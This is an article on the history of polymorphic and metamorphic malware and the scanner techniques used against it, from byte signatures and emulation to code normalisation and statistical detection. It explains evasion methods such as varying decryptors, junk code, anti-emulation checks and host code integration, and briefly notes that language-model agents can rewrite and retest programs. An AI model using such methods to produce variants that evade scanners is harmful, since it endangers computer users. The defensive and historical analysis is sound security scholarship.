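# Polymorphic and metamorphic malware and the limits of signature-based containment

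## How a signature works and why a fixed program is easy to contain

Malware is software written to damage a computer, take control of it or spy on its owner. Since the late 1980s antivirus programs have recognised malware mostly by signature, a pattern such as a sequence of bytes that a scanner searches for in each file. This works as long as the malware looks the same in every copy. In 1990 virus writers began to release programs that changed from copy to copy. Polymorphic malware encrypts its main code and varies the short routine that decrypts it, while metamorphic malware rewrites all of its code. A defender facing either kind needs an invariant, a feature that stays the same in every copy. A program that never changes is the simplest example of how an invariant helps.

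In everyday speech "virus" covers all malware, but the word also has a narrower sense. Kephart's IBM patent, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*, uses Fred Cohen's definition of a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. The virus spreads when the infected file is moved, which in the 1980s usually meant on a floppy disk. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network and needs no host file. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a famous early worm onto the Internet in November 1988. A trojan horse does not copy itself. Its author hides unwanted code inside a program that people choose to install.

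### Patterns, wildcards and hashes

A file is a string of bytes. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers write as two hexadecimal digits, from 00 to FF. Suppose a defender wants to find every copy of a harmless thirteen-byte file that holds the text BLUE TEAPOT 7. In hexadecimal, the file is `42 4C 55 45 20 54 45 41 50 4F 54 20 37`.

The simplest signature is a sequence of bytes from the malware, such as `54 45 41 50 4F 54`, which spells TEAPOT. The scanner reports a match wherever that sequence appears, regardless of the surrounding bytes. A wildcard signature leaves part of the pattern open. In the notation used by ClamAV, an open-source scanner, two question marks stand for any single byte and an asterisk stands for any number of bytes (*Body-based Signature Content Format*). A file hash is a short number computed from the entire contents of a file by a fixed formula. The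 scanner compares this number with a list of hashes of known malware.

Small edits to the file affect these signatures differently:

| File | `54 45 41 50 4F 54` | `54 45 41 50 ?? 54` | `54 45 41 * 50 4F 54` | Hash of the original file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLUE TEAPOT 7 (original) | match | match | match | match |
| BLUE TEAPOT 8 | match | match | match | no match |
| BLUE TEAPAT 7 | no match | match | no match | no match |
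| BLUE TEA POT 7 (one byte added) | no match | no match | match | no match |
| BLUE TEACOT 7 | no match | no match | no match | no match |

Changing any byte of a file changes its hash, so ClamAV's *File hash signatures* recommends the method only for static malware. The byte pattern still matches after any edit outside its six bytes. Each wildcard allows for only the kind of edit its author foresaw.

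Wildcards are nearly as old as scanners. The trade journal Virus Bulletin (1989) printed Macintosh virus patterns that were mostly gaps. One specified two bytes, skipped fifteen, specified one more, skipped twelve and ended on a single byte.

### Why length matters

TEAPOT is a poor signature because a kitchen shop's stock program may well contain the same six bytes. Flagging that harmless program as malicious would be a false positive. False positives can do as much damage as a virus. In April 2010, a faulty update to McAfee's scanner flagged svchost.exe, an ordinary part of Windows XP, and made computers restart repeatedly.

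If the bytes of harmless files were random, a pattern of *n* bytes would match at any given position with probability 1/256ⁿ. A two-byte pattern would then appear about sixteen times in every megabyte, and a twelve-byte pattern almost never. But compilers and shared libraries put the same long sequences into thousands of unrelated products, so a defender has to measure how common a candidate pattern is. Kephart's method counts short runs of bytes in a collection of ordinary programs and uses the counts to estimate how common the whole pattern is.

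Researchers at the antivirus company Symantec built a later version of this idea. The system that Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, in *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, describe multiplies together the probability of each byte given the four bytes before it. For a byte *e* that follows *abcd*, the estimate is

p(e | abcd) = (1 − ε) × count(abcde) / count(abcd) + ε × p(e | bcd)

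The counts come from harmless software. The weight ε is large when *abcd* is rare in that software and small when it is common, so the estimate relies more on the shorter context *bcd* when there is little data on the longer one. If *abcd* occurs 32 times, the two parts count equally. The system discards any candidate whose total probability is too high.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the collection of programs used to make it. Symantec acquired IBM's earlier technology in the mid-1990s and found that it caused many false positives. Its engineers thought this happened because IBM had served mainly companies, whose software is fairly easy to sample, while home users run a much wider range of programs.

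Making the pattern longer cuts false positives but reduces coverage, because each added byte may differ in the next variant. Suppose a virus writer's revision changes each byte with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. A 12-byte pattern then still matches 89 per cent of the time and a 48-byte pattern 62 per cent. A hash of a 10,000-byte file amounts to a pattern as long as the file, so it would essentially never match. Kephart suggests lengths of roughly 12 to 36 bytes, while Griffin and colleagues settled on 48 after testing.

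### From one captured copy to every scanner

A signature starts with an infected program that someone notices and sends in, as ClamAV invites users to do with any malware its scanner misses. An analyst then looks for a stretch of code to serve as the pattern. In Kephart's procedure, the analyst first runs the infected program on an isolated machine and lets the virus infect some decoy programs, then compares the copies and excludes the bytes that vary. The analyst also excludes data such as text messages and numerical constants, even if they have not varied so far, because a virus or a person can change them more easily than working instructions.

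The analyst picks a candidate signature from what remains and checks it against harmless software. Symantec used several terabytes of such software. The finished signature goes into an update. Cisco says that its Talos group maintains ClamAV's signature set and signs it digitally to prevent tampering, and that each user's copy of the scanner can download it. In 1989, Virus Bulletin distributed signatures on paper, printing hexadecimal patterns that readers could search for with disk utilities.

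*Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes the first antivirus programs as little more than string-searching tools. Reading whole files was slow on the machines of the day, but most viruses were under four kilobytes long and attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program. Scanners could therefore rely on a virus's position as well as its code, and catch the vast majority of viruses while reading less than eight kilobytes of each file.

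A fixed program favours the defender because an analyst has to extract its signature only once to protect everyone who installs the update. In an IBM patent, Arnold, Chess and colleagues proposed automating the whole process, so that a signature extracted from one detected infection would protect an entire network.

The advantage depends on the assumption that one captured copy represents all copies. Kephart's decoys are a way to test this. If the analyst has only one sample and skips the decoys, the procedure has nothing to compare and treats the entire virus as invariant. Hash signatures depend most on the assumption, which became a problem for Symantec as the assumption weakened. In 2008, the company saw more than a million distinct malware samples, more than in all previous years combined. Most existing signatures were hashes, and each typically covered one file. Griffin and colleagues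 describe a resulting delivery problem, in which the company had to send an exponentially growing list of signatures to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day.

Making a modified copy of a virus takes little effort. By September 1989 four clones of nVIR B, a Macintosh virus, were in circulation, and David Ferbrache wrote in Virus Bulletin that a person with a binary editor could produce each of them in a few minutes. The clones used new names for the components that the virus added to a file. Early detection tools recognised the virus by the original names and so missed the clones, but tools that searched the code for byte strings could still find them. The code therefore provided a better signature than the names, which were easy to change.

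In the most recent cases, software does this editing. A language model is an AI system trained on text that can write and rewrite code on request. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, observe the result and act again. It can therefore rewrite a program, check whether the new version still works, and try again if it doesn't.

### Containment

Containment means stopping malware that is already loose from spreading further or doing more harm. Its main forms are these:

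- Scanning and removal finds infected files and deletes or repairs them.
- Filtering blocks malicious traffic at the edge of a network or at a mail server.
- Closing the hole means fixing the software flaw through which the malware enters.
- Limiting connections caps how many other machines a computer can contact in a given time, which slows a worm down.
- Isolation takes infected machines off the network.
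- Where malware depends on its author's servers or on an online account, the companies that host them can cut those off.

An outbreak shrinks only if defenders remove infections faster than the malware creates new ones, and any copies a scanner misses can reinfect the files it has cleaned. If the program never changes, a single pattern finds every copy and can be used in both the scanner and the filter. Other measures, such as patching and isolation, depend much less on what the code looks like. Patching a flaw keeps out every version of a worm that relied on it, but defenders still have to know that a machine is infected before they can isolate it.

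Signature scanning is a form of static detection, which examines a file's contents without running it. Behavioural detection examines what a program does when it runs. For example, a game that starts rewriting other program files is suspicious whatever bytes it contains. However, the program has to run somewhere before its behaviour can be observed, and some harmless programs, such as installers, also modify other software.

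Static detection can also work without malware signatures. Keith Jackson, writing in the same 1989 issue of Virus Bulletin, pointed out that methods aimed at specific viruses will always miss new ones, and recommended checksums instead. The user records a hash-like number for each clean program and recalculates it later to detect any alteration, whatever its cause. Jackson had yet to find a product that could check large numbers of files in the few seconds a user would tolerate. Ször and Ferrie observed in *Hunting For Metamorphic* that neither checksums nor behaviour blocking ever became more popular than the scanner. Griffin and colleagues attributed the scanner's dominance to its very low false-positive rate, which Symantec required to stay below 0.1 per cent.

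### Cascade

One of the first viruses to make scanning difficult used encryption, which scrambles data according to a formula and a key. For example, shifting each letter of TEAPOT one place forward in the alphabet gives UFBQPU, and shifting each letter two places gives VGCRQV. A scanner searching for the six bytes of TEAPOT finds neither. However, a processor cannot run scrambled instructions, so an encrypted virus has to carry an unencrypted decryptor, a short routine that runs first, unscrambles the body and passes control to it.

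Cascade appeared in late 1987 and infected COM files, a simple type of MS-DOS program file. It got its name because it made the letters on the screen fall to the bottom. According to the National Computer Security Association's *Cascade Virus* (1990), the virus's author had adapted it from a trojan that posed as a utility for turning off the Num Lock light. One version added 1,701 bytes to each file it infected and encrypted all but the first 35. The encryption used the host program's length, so the encrypted part looked different from one host to another.

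But the decryptor stayed the same from copy to copy, which made the virus relatively easy to detect, as Kaspersky's *Cascade virus* notes. The association's report printed a 34-byte signature covering almost all of the unencrypted part, and an eight-byte one for readers who searched at a fixed position.

Taking the signature from the decryptor instead of the body worked for most encrypted viruses. Nachenberg says their decryptors have at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, usually enough to identify one virus. But a short decryptor allows only a short signature, so a scanner might flag a clean program. It might also detect a real infection but name the wrong strain, which matters when repairing the file.

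Antivirus researchers dealt with this using a technique they called x-raying. When the scanner found a suspicious decryptor, it tried to undo the encryption itself, guessing that the virus used one of a few simple schemes, and then examined the body. Perriot and Ferrie's *Principles and Practise of X-Raying* dates an early use to 1988, for repairing files that Cascade had infected. The decrypted body, like the decryptor, was the same in every copy, and because it was longer, it gave a more reliable match than the decryptor alone.

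## The 1260 virus and the Dark Avenger Mutation Engine: viruses that changed their decryptors

Scanners could find Cascade because it copied the same decryptor into every file. The first polymorphic virus, which varied its decryptor from file to file, appeared in January 1990. Mark Washburn had written it in the United States, starting from an older virus called Vienna, whose code Ralf Burger had printed in a book. It became known as 1260 because it added 1,260 bytes to each COM file it infected. *Virus Report 1260 virus* gives Minnesota as its place of origin.

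Like Cascade, 1260 had an encrypted body behind a short decryptor. Fridrik Skulason, an antivirus researcher who analyzed it for Virus Bulletin (1990), found only eight working instructions in the decryptor. Three loaded two keys and a starting address. The other five formed a loop that applied both keys to a piece of the body, moved to the next piece, altered one of the keys and repeated. With each infection, the virus used new keys and swapped some instructions whose order made no difference. It also scattered among them a random number of junk instructions that had no effect on the outcome, such as adding one to a number the decryptor never used.

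The longest byte sequence common to all files infected with 1260 was three bytes, according to Skulason. *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, by the antivirus company Dr Solomon Software, gives the length as two bytes, and as one byte for V2P6, one of Washburn's later viruses. Even three bytes are far too few for a signature.

Every infected file began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end, and all eight working instructions lay somewhere in the first 39 bytes after that point. Skulason suggested using both of these constant features for detection. Because the instructions were in no fixed order, a scanner couldn't find them by matching a byte pattern and needed a small program to check for them. Many vendors couldn't write one. They had been taking their search strings from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or a competitor's product, and Dr Solomon Software says that many products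 still failed to detect Washburn's viruses two years later. Products that checked for possible decryptors raised more false alarms, because an uninfected file was more likely to resemble one of many decryptors than to contain a fixed 24-byte string.

Checksum programs could still detect 1260, but they could miss Starship, a polymorphic virus that Dr Solomon Software describes in *1992 Michelangelo*. Starship infected files only while someone was copying them from the hard disk to a floppy, so the files on the hard disk, which the checksum program had on record, never changed.

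Skulason inferred from 1260's design that it was meant to cause problems for antivirus developers. Washburn also published the source code. Virus writers took up the idea but hardly used the code. The first polymorphic viruses to spread widely were Tequila and Maltese Amoeba, in 1991. *Polymorphic and Stealth viruses*, a student paper, dates Tequila's outbreak to April of that year and says that most major scanners could not detect it reliably until September.

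### How a few choices multiply

A very small decryptor can take a great many forms. Suppose one has three set-up steps, which can come in any order, followed by a loop of three steps in a fixed order. The loop unscrambles a byte, moves to the next byte and repeats. Any of four processor registers, which are small storage slots for numbers, can hold the key. The routine can move to the next byte in three equivalent ways. Each of four places in the routine can contain one of five junk instructions, or none.

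| What varies | Choices | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the set-up steps | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 6 |
| Register that holds the key | 4 | 24 |
| Way of moving to the next byte | 3 | 72 |
| Junk at four places | 6⁴ = 1,296 | 93,312 |
| Key, from 1 to 255 | 255 | 23,794,560 |

Most of the variation among the nearly 24 million decryptors comes from the key and the junk instructions. Using a wildcard for the key removes a factor of 255, and skipping the five junk instructions removes a factor of 1,296. That leaves 72 patterns, which a scanner could list.

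To defeat scanners, virus writers therefore had to vary the features that scanners relied on. In *The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses*, Skulason explains where each detection method fails. Junk instructions defeat a pattern whose wildcards each stand for one byte. Variable-length wildcards can handle junk instructions, but they fail when the virus also changes its registers, instruction order or encryption method. Listing many patterns works until the list becomes unreasonably long.

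Viruses with a modest number of decryptors are called oligomorphic. They fall between Cascade, which has one decryptor, and fully polymorphic viruses. Win95/Memorial, a Windows 95 virus, could build 96 decryptor patterns. Ször and Ferrie considered it possible but impractical to detect Memorial by its decryptors, and most products decrypted the virus and looked for its body. Some products still missed some copies. An analyst who collects samples without working out how the virus generates its decryptors can easily miss a few patterns. If all 96 were equally likely, the analyst would need an average of 494 infected files to see every one.

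Decoy files don't always help. Skulason describes "slow polymorphic" viruses, which use the same decryptor for every copy made on one machine. An analyst who infects a hundred decoys on that machine would conclude that the decryptor never changes.

### The Mutation Engine

Only people who could write their own decryptor generator could use Washburn's method. A Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger removed that obstacle with the Mutation Engine, or MtE. A mutation engine is the part of a program, or a separate tool, that produces the changed copies. Dr Solomon Software dates MtE to January 1992, though some later accounts say 1991.

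*Mutation Engine Report* (Yetiser, 1992) describes the engine as a module of about two kilobytes that a programmer could link into any virus. The virus passed code to the module, which encrypted it and generated a matching decryptor. The package included documentation and a simple demonstration virus called Dedicated. Its users had to know how to program but did not need to understand how the engine worked.

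MtE exploited the many ways an Intel processor can do the same calculation. It could switch registers, replace one instruction with several equivalent ones, and put a long run of redundant instructions before the decryption loop. The decryptor's length also varied. Virus Bulletin put the number of possible forms in the billions.

Dark Avenger's reasons are less clear. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy*, the engine appeared on several electronic bulletin boards with instructions and a telephone number for technical support. Dark Avenger told a British publication that it was "far from perfect" but "good enough to show the idea". Yetiser, who analysed the engine closely, claimed not to know why anyone would do such a thing.

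John McAfee, whose company sold the scanner SCAN, called the engine "the next major nightmare" in an interview for *Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992). The large number of viruses people expected never appeared. Dr Solomon Software counted a dozen or two that used MtE, and the researcher Howard Fuhs later counted about 36. There were so few because a scanner that could recognise MtE's decryptors in one virus could recognise them in nearly every other virus that used the engine. *New Computer Viruses* (1992), in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, detected the viruses by looking for the engine.

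Other people then wrote their own engines. A Dutch programmer wrote the Trident Polymorphic Engine, released later in 1992, and thanked Dark Avenger in its documentation. *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (Nachenberg, 1996) reports that researchers had identified 50 engines by mid-1996, 13 of them in circulation outside laboratories.

### Bontchev's tests

Vesselin Bontchev, of the Virus Test Center at the University of Hamburg, measured how well scanners coped with MtE. Bontchev generated more than 9,000 copies of an MtE virus, ran each scanner over them and counted the misses. VIRUS-L Digest (1992), an issue of a mailing list on computer viruses, carried these results in June:

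| Scanner | Copies missed, of about 9,469 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 7.9% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 7.0% |
| F-PROT 2.03a | 13 | 0.14% |
| SCAN 89-B | 4 | 0.04% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 0.01% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital Dispatch's MtE detector | 0 | 0% |

Ször and Ferrie, looking back on Bontchev's tests, say that most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10 per cent.

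A bulletin in the name of McAfee Associates, which the company disowned, advertised SCAN as 99.95 per cent effective because it had only four misses. Bontchev objected that SCAN had failed. He considered a scanner acceptable if it recognised 90 per cent of all known viruses, but held that it must find every copy of a virus to count as detecting it.

This sounds pedantic until one follows what happens after a scan. Take a machine with 1,000 programs, all infected, and a scanner that misses 10 per cent of copies. It flags 900 programs, and the owner restores them from clean backups. The 100 infected programs that it missed are still there. When someone runs them, the virus infects the 900 clean programs again, each with a fresh decryptor, and the scanner cannot recognise 90 of those. Now it misses 190. After the next clean-up it misses 271. After *n* rounds the share of programs with an infection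 that the scanner can't see is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes one half at the seventh round, 90 per cent at the twenty-second and 99 per cent at the forty-fourth. Ször and Ferrie describe the end point, a machine on which everything is infected and the scanner reports nothing. The process works like a ratchet. Cleaning gives each visible copy another chance to come back in an invisible form, while the invisible copies stay where they are.

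The calculation assumes that the owner restores only the flagged files and never gets a better scanner. An editorial in Virus Bulletin in September 1992 reported that some practitioners thought 99 per cent detection, or even less, was adequate, because a handful of flagged files was enough to show that the machine was infected, and the owner should then delete every program and reinstall from clean masters. That would stop the ratchet, but it is a lot to ask of an owner whose scanner has flagged only a few files, and it doesn't help if the scanner misses the machine's only infected file. Even SCAN's tiny miss rate would leave at least one infected program behind about a third of the time on a fully infected machine with 1,000 programs.

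No test of this kind could show that a scanner was reliable, because one that found all 9,469 random copies could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, miss up to about one copy in 3,000. Bontchev later used 20,000 copies. Skulason, who wrote F-PROT, ran it overnight on slightly more than a million files encrypted with MtE. It found them all, which lowers the limit to about one in 330,000.

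Testing many copies also matters because the engine produced some kinds of decryptor rarely. Yetiser sorted the decryptors into types and found that one type accounted for only 1.5 per cent of them. F-PROT 2.04 missed three of 1,000 copies of Pogue, another MtE virus, and all three were of this type. A further 5.5 per cent of copies were unencrypted. Ordinary signatures could match their bodies, yet F-PROT and SCAN mistook some of them for other viruses.

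Stolz (1992), replying to Bontchev on the newsgroup comp.virus, pointed out that an analyst could in principle prove a detector reliable by working from the engine instead of its output. The analyst would reconstruct the algorithm, derive the full set of decryptors it could produce, and then prove that the detector covered the set. Stolz thought deriving the set was the hardest step. The developer of Digital Dispatch's detector, one of the two with no misses, had taken an informal version of this approach by basing the detector on a full analysis of MtE.

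### Letting the virus decrypt itself

Such an analysis covered only one engine, so each new engine required another. One common method against MtE was to assume a file was infected and follow its opening instructions one by one, clearing the file at the first instruction MtE could not have produced. An engine that used every possible instruction would defeat this method. A scanner that recognised only the decryptor could not repair the file, because the virus usually kept the original program's missing bytes inside its encrypted part. X-raying could reach the encrypted body, but several layers of encryption would stop it.

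In the mid-1990s several companies adopted a more general method, which Nachenberg calls generic decryption. It rests on emulation, which means running a suspect program in a simulated computer so that a scanner can watch it unpack itself:

1. The scanner loads the file into software that imitates a processor and its memory. Whatever the program does there, it cannot touch the real disk.
2. The emulator carries out the program's instructions from the start. In an infected file these lead to the decryptor.
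3. The decryptor does its usual work and unscrambles the virus body in the simulated memory.
4. At regular intervals the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed, using ordinary signatures taken from the body.
5. If it finds one, it reports the virus by name. If it doesn't, a control module decides whether to continue or give up.

A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can spread, and every decrypted copy looks the same, so a scanner can detect it without any information about the decryptor. Ször and Ferrie describe the point after decryption as a moment when the scanner can take a snapshot of the whole body, although a long enough piece of it will do.

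### Knowing when to stop

Emulation is slow, and most files a scanner examines are clean. The scanner can stop emulating an infected file when it finds a match, but a clean file never produces one, so the control module has to decide when to stop. Nachenberg estimated that five minutes per program would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but at that rate 1,000 programs would take more than 83 hours. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast, but a virus whose decryptor began with enough junk instructions would escape detection. Nachenberg compared the choice to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will finish.

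Vendors settled for rules of thumb. A normal program usually uses the results of its calculations, while a polymorphic decryptor may throw many of them away, so a scanner could spend longer emulating programs that did this. These rules were hard to maintain. Nachenberg warned in a Symantec white paper that rules tuned to 500 viruses might miss ten of them after a change meant to catch five new ones. The paper was promoting an alternative called Striker, which held a profile of each known polymorphic virus and engine and stopped emulating a program once its behaviour ruled out every profile. This saved time on clean files but made the scanner more dependent on analysts having already studied an engine.

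One way virus writers attacked the emulator was to overload it with computation. Win95/Bistro, which appeared in October 2000, sometimes began with a block of useless code that could repeat millions of times. Another Windows virus, Win32/Crypto, found its decryption key by trial and error, so an emulator had to run the search too.

A second way to defeat emulation was to make the program behave differently under it. Skulason raised the possibility of a decryptor that timed itself and decrypted the body only if it seemed to be running on a real machine. A decryptor could also use instructions that worked on one model of processor and produced garbage on others. Nachenberg estimated that covering every major type of processor would mean emulating each file 20 times, which would make the scanner too slow to use. Even in an ordinary host program, a virus that took control only after the user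 pressed a certain key would never start in an emulator, where nobody was typing.

Some of these tricks also limit the virus's spread. A virus that runs only on an 80286 processor cannot infect newer machines, and one that decrypts itself only half the time loses half its chances to spread. Analysts could still write a dedicated detector by hand for each virus that resisted emulation, which was practical as long as such viruses remained few.

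Some vendors never caught up with polymorphic viruses. In an early Virus Bulletin *Comparative Review*, AntiVirus+ from Iris Software detected 97.4 per cent of the standard test set but only 12.6 per cent of the polymorphic one. Skulason describes another company that obtained the samples of a polymorphic virus before a review and seems to have added search strings for only those files. Its scanner scored 100 per cent, but a later examination found that its real detection rate was 5 per cent.

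In 2001 Ször and Ferrie wrote that most polymorphic viruses were "considered boring". Polymorphic DOS viruses had put an end to some scanners, and viruses written in office software's macro languages had put an end to others. The remaining scanners had become much stronger, largely because of their emulators. A virus writer might spend weeks or months on a new mutation engine, but the decrypted body was the same in every copy, and Nachenberg reported that an analyst with generic decryption could add detection for the virus in minutes or hours.

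## Zmist and Simile: viruses that rewrote their whole body

Emulation worked against polymorphic viruses because their decrypted body was the same in every copy. A metamorphic virus rewrites the body too, so a scanner never has a constant body to match. Ször and Ferrie distinguish the two kinds by whether a constant body is ever exposed. A metamorphic virus may still encrypt itself, as Zmist and Simile usually did, but its decrypted body differs from one copy to the next.

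Such a virus also can't keep a fixed block of data, such as the names of the system functions it calls, because that data would make a good signature. It has to build the data with instructions, which it can vary like the rest of its code.

### Rearranging the same code

A program is easiest to rewrite as source code, the text that a compiler turns into machine instructions. Win32/Apparition carried its own source. Whenever it found a compiler on a machine, it added and removed junk in the source and recompiled itself, so the new copy looked completely different. Apparition never became a major problem, but Ször and Ferrie thought the method would be more dangerous on Linux, where the standard system often included a compiler.

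Most later viruses changed their machine code directly. Win95/Regswap, which the virus writer Vecna created in December 1998, kept its instructions but exchanged the registers they used. An article in Virus Bulletin (2006) prints the same fragment from two copies. One copy puts the number 4 into a register with the bytes `BE 04 00 00 00`, and the other uses `BB 04 00 00 00`. Only the second half of the first byte differs, so a scanner that allows half-byte wildcards can search for `B? 04 00 00 00`. The fragment also contains a six-byte instruction that is identical in both copies.

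The BadBoy family of DOS viruses reordered its eight subroutines, which are separate blocks of code that call one another. They could appear in any order, so there were 8! = 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible versions. Win32/Ghost, discovered in May 2000, had ten subroutines and therefore 10! = 3,628,800 possible versions.

Detecting Ghost by file hash would take millions of hashes, but shuffling the subroutines leaves the inside of each one almost unchanged, so a pattern from the middle of one subroutine appears in all 3,628,800 versions. The scanner has to search the whole virus for the pattern instead of checking a fixed position, and the analyst has to avoid bytes that hold the distance to another subroutine, since these change with the order. Ször and Ferrie confirm that search strings could detect both BadBoy and Ghost.

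Win32/Evol, from July 2000, also changed the code inside its subroutines, replacing instructions with equivalent ones and inserting junk between them. It disguised its constants too, in the way that a program can produce the number 100 by adding 40 to 60. Wildcard patterns based on two of Evol's most distinctive numbers stopped working after the third generation, so a pattern tested only on early copies would have seemed reliable.

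Win95/Zperm, which appeared the same summer, scattered its instructions around a block of memory and connected them with jumps. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could find it in files or in memory. However, the processor still ran Zperm's main instructions in the same order in every copy, so a scanner that followed the jumps could recover that order.

Zombie, the Russian virus writer who created Zperm, made its engine available to others. Two of them used it for Win95/Bistro, the virus whose useless loops slowed down emulators. Bistro sometimes also rewrote 480 bytes of the host program, so a scanner that removed the virus couldn't restore the host exactly. If the host was itself a virus or worm, Bistro could turn it into a new variant that existing signatures might miss.

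### Zmist

Zombie released Win95/Zmist in early 2001. Zmist took its host program apart and inserted itself among the host's instructions, instead of attaching itself to the beginning or end of the program.

To insert itself into a host program, Zmist identified the type and length of each of the host's instructions. It moved some of them aside, put its own code in the gap and corrected every address that pointed to something it had moved. When a jump could no longer reach its target, Zmist replaced it with a longer one, which moved the code again and required more corrections. The process always ended, because each jump needed lengthening at most once. If Zmist could not tell whether some bytes were instructions or data, it left the file alone.

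This took 32 megabytes of working memory, and Zmist attempted it only on machines with at least 16 megabytes of physical memory. Ször and Ferrie saw no crashes in their test infections. They wrote that nobody, including Zombie, had expected the method to work.

About eight times in ten, Zmist encrypted its body and broke the decryptor into small pieces, which it spread through the host and linked with jumps. About one time in ten it inserted its body without encryption. In the remaining cases it only put jumps between the host's instructions and left no copy of itself.

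Zmist did not alter the host's starting point. In some infected files, a call or jump soon after that point led to the decryptor. In others, the decryptor was part of the host's sequence of instructions, and nothing in the file pointed to it. An emulator might run such a host for a long time without reaching the virus. A user might also run the host without reaching it, and then the virus did not spread. Like a slow polymorphic virus, Zmist could mislead an analyst who infected decoy files on a single machine, because it rewrote its body only once per machine and those files differed only in their decryptors.

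### Simile

Simile appeared in March 2002 in *29A*, a magazine by and for virus writers. Its author used the name The Mental Driller. Perriot, Ferrie and Ször (2002), in *Striking Similarities*, put its source at about 14,000 lines, of which the metamorphic engine took up some 90 per cent. They describe five steps by which it produced a new body:

1. It translated its machine code into an intermediate form that did not depend on any particular processor.
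2. It shrank this form by removing redundant instructions that earlier generations had added.
3. It rearranged the code, for example by reordering subroutines or by splitting blocks and joining the parts with jumps.
4. It expanded the code again with new redundant instructions.
5. It translated the result back into machine code.

The second step keeps the virus from growing without limit. An engine that only expanded its code would expand the previous generation's junk along with the rest of the virus. Simile began at about 32 kilobytes. If each generation had doubled in size, the tenth would have reached 32 megabytes, far larger than most of the programs it infected. Virus Bulletin calls the alternation of shrinking and expanding the "accordion model".

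Simile shrank its code by applying a list of rules, each of which replaced a roundabout operation with a direct one. Three simple ones show how different code can end up the same:

| Code in a copy | Reduced form |
|---|---|
| Subtract a register from itself | Set the register to 0 |
| Combine a register with itself by exclusive-or | Set the register to 0 |
| Put a number on the stack, then move it from there to a register | Set the register to that number |

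(The stack is an area of memory for temporary values.)

A defender can apply the same rules to reduce a suspect program to a standard form before looking for a signature, which is called code normalisation. Virus Bulletin gives an example using fragments from two generations of Simile. The fragments share almost no instructions, but both spell out the name kernel32.dll, a Windows system file, and then get its memory address from Windows. After normalisation, they share instructions that a scanner can match. The article describes this as the perfect solution for Simile but very hard to implement, and gives no error rate. It recommends checking a file's structure first, where possible, to avoid normalising every file.

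Simile also resisted emulation. Some copies read a counter in the processor and, depending on one bit of its value, either decrypted the virus body or exited. If the bit had the wrong value in an emulator, the program exited without doing anything suspicious. The same check also prevented some infections, because it could make the virus exit on real machines.

### Looking for shape, order and behaviour

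Ször and Ferrie argued that perfect detection of a metamorphic virus required a routine that could recover the essential instructions from any copy. They also described several methods that needed less computation, but did not measure their error rates.

Geometric detection looks for changes to the structure of a file. When Zmist encrypted itself, it needed room for the decrypted body, so it made the host's data section at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. A scanner could check for this difference without examining any code. But compressed programs, which unpack themselves when they run, can show the same difference, so the check produces false positives. Zmist also marked infected files with a letter Z in an unused field, to avoid infecting them twice. Checking for both signs made false positives less likely but could not rule them out, and Zmist's author, Zombie, removed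 the marker in the next version.

Disassembly translates a file's bytes into instructions before the scanner searches them. A plain byte search can mistake one thing for another because the same bytes have different meanings in different places. For example, `66 3D 4D 5A` is an instruction that viruses use to check whether a file is a program, but after the byte `BF`, the same four bytes are a number to load into a register. Disassembly avoids this mistake and lets the scanner skip junk instructions. It was enough to detect Win95/Puron, which added junk and jumps but always carried out the same main instructions in the same order.

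Virus Bulletin describes a more general version, in which the scanner follows the jumps to restore the original order, discards known junk and compares what is left with a pattern of instructions. The pattern can, for instance, require two instructions to use the same register without specifying which one. The scanner stops checking a file at the first instruction that neither the pattern nor a list of permitted extras allows, so it spends little time on most clean files. For Zmist and Simile, the article recommends combining this method with an emulator.

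A scanner can also use an emulator to check for results that stay the same when the code changes. All viruses in one class of ACG, a complex metamorphic DOS virus, had the same two values in the processor's registers when they made a certain request to the operating system. Evol built its constants on the stack before using them, so a scanner that paused the emulator at the right moment could read them there. These methods fail if the virus does not act during emulation. Some viruses spread only on certain days, and Win32/Magistr did not infect files without an Internet connection.

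### Statistical detection

A statistical detector does not need to find any particular instruction. Wong (2006), in *Analysis and Detection of Metamorphic Computer Viruses*, tested one based on hidden Markov models. Such a model treats a program as a sequence of instruction types, such as move, add and jump, and ignores each instruction's registers and numbers. It assumes that the program passes through a few unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for which instruction type appears and which state comes next. Training sets these probabilities to make the sequences found in known viruses as likely as possible.

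A new program then receives a score,

score = (1/T) × log P(O₁, O₂, …, O_T | model)

where O₁ to O_T are its T instruction types in order. Dividing by T allows a fair comparison between programs of different lengths. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector assigns the program to the virus family.

Wong generated 200 viruses with the Next Generation Virus Creation Kit (NGVCK), a tool that produces differently written versions of a virus. Wong trained each model on 160 of them and tested it on the other 40, along with 25 viruses from other kits and 40 ordinary utility programs. Five ways of dividing the viruses and five model sizes gave 25 models.

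Seven models separated the NGVCK viruses perfectly from the other files. When Wong set the thresholds to catch at least 90 per cent of the viruses, the models wrongly assigned between 0 and 7.7 per cent of the other 65 files to the family. One model caught 97.5 per cent of the viruses with a false-positive rate of 3.1 per cent, but a slightly higher threshold lowered these figures to 90 per cent and zero.

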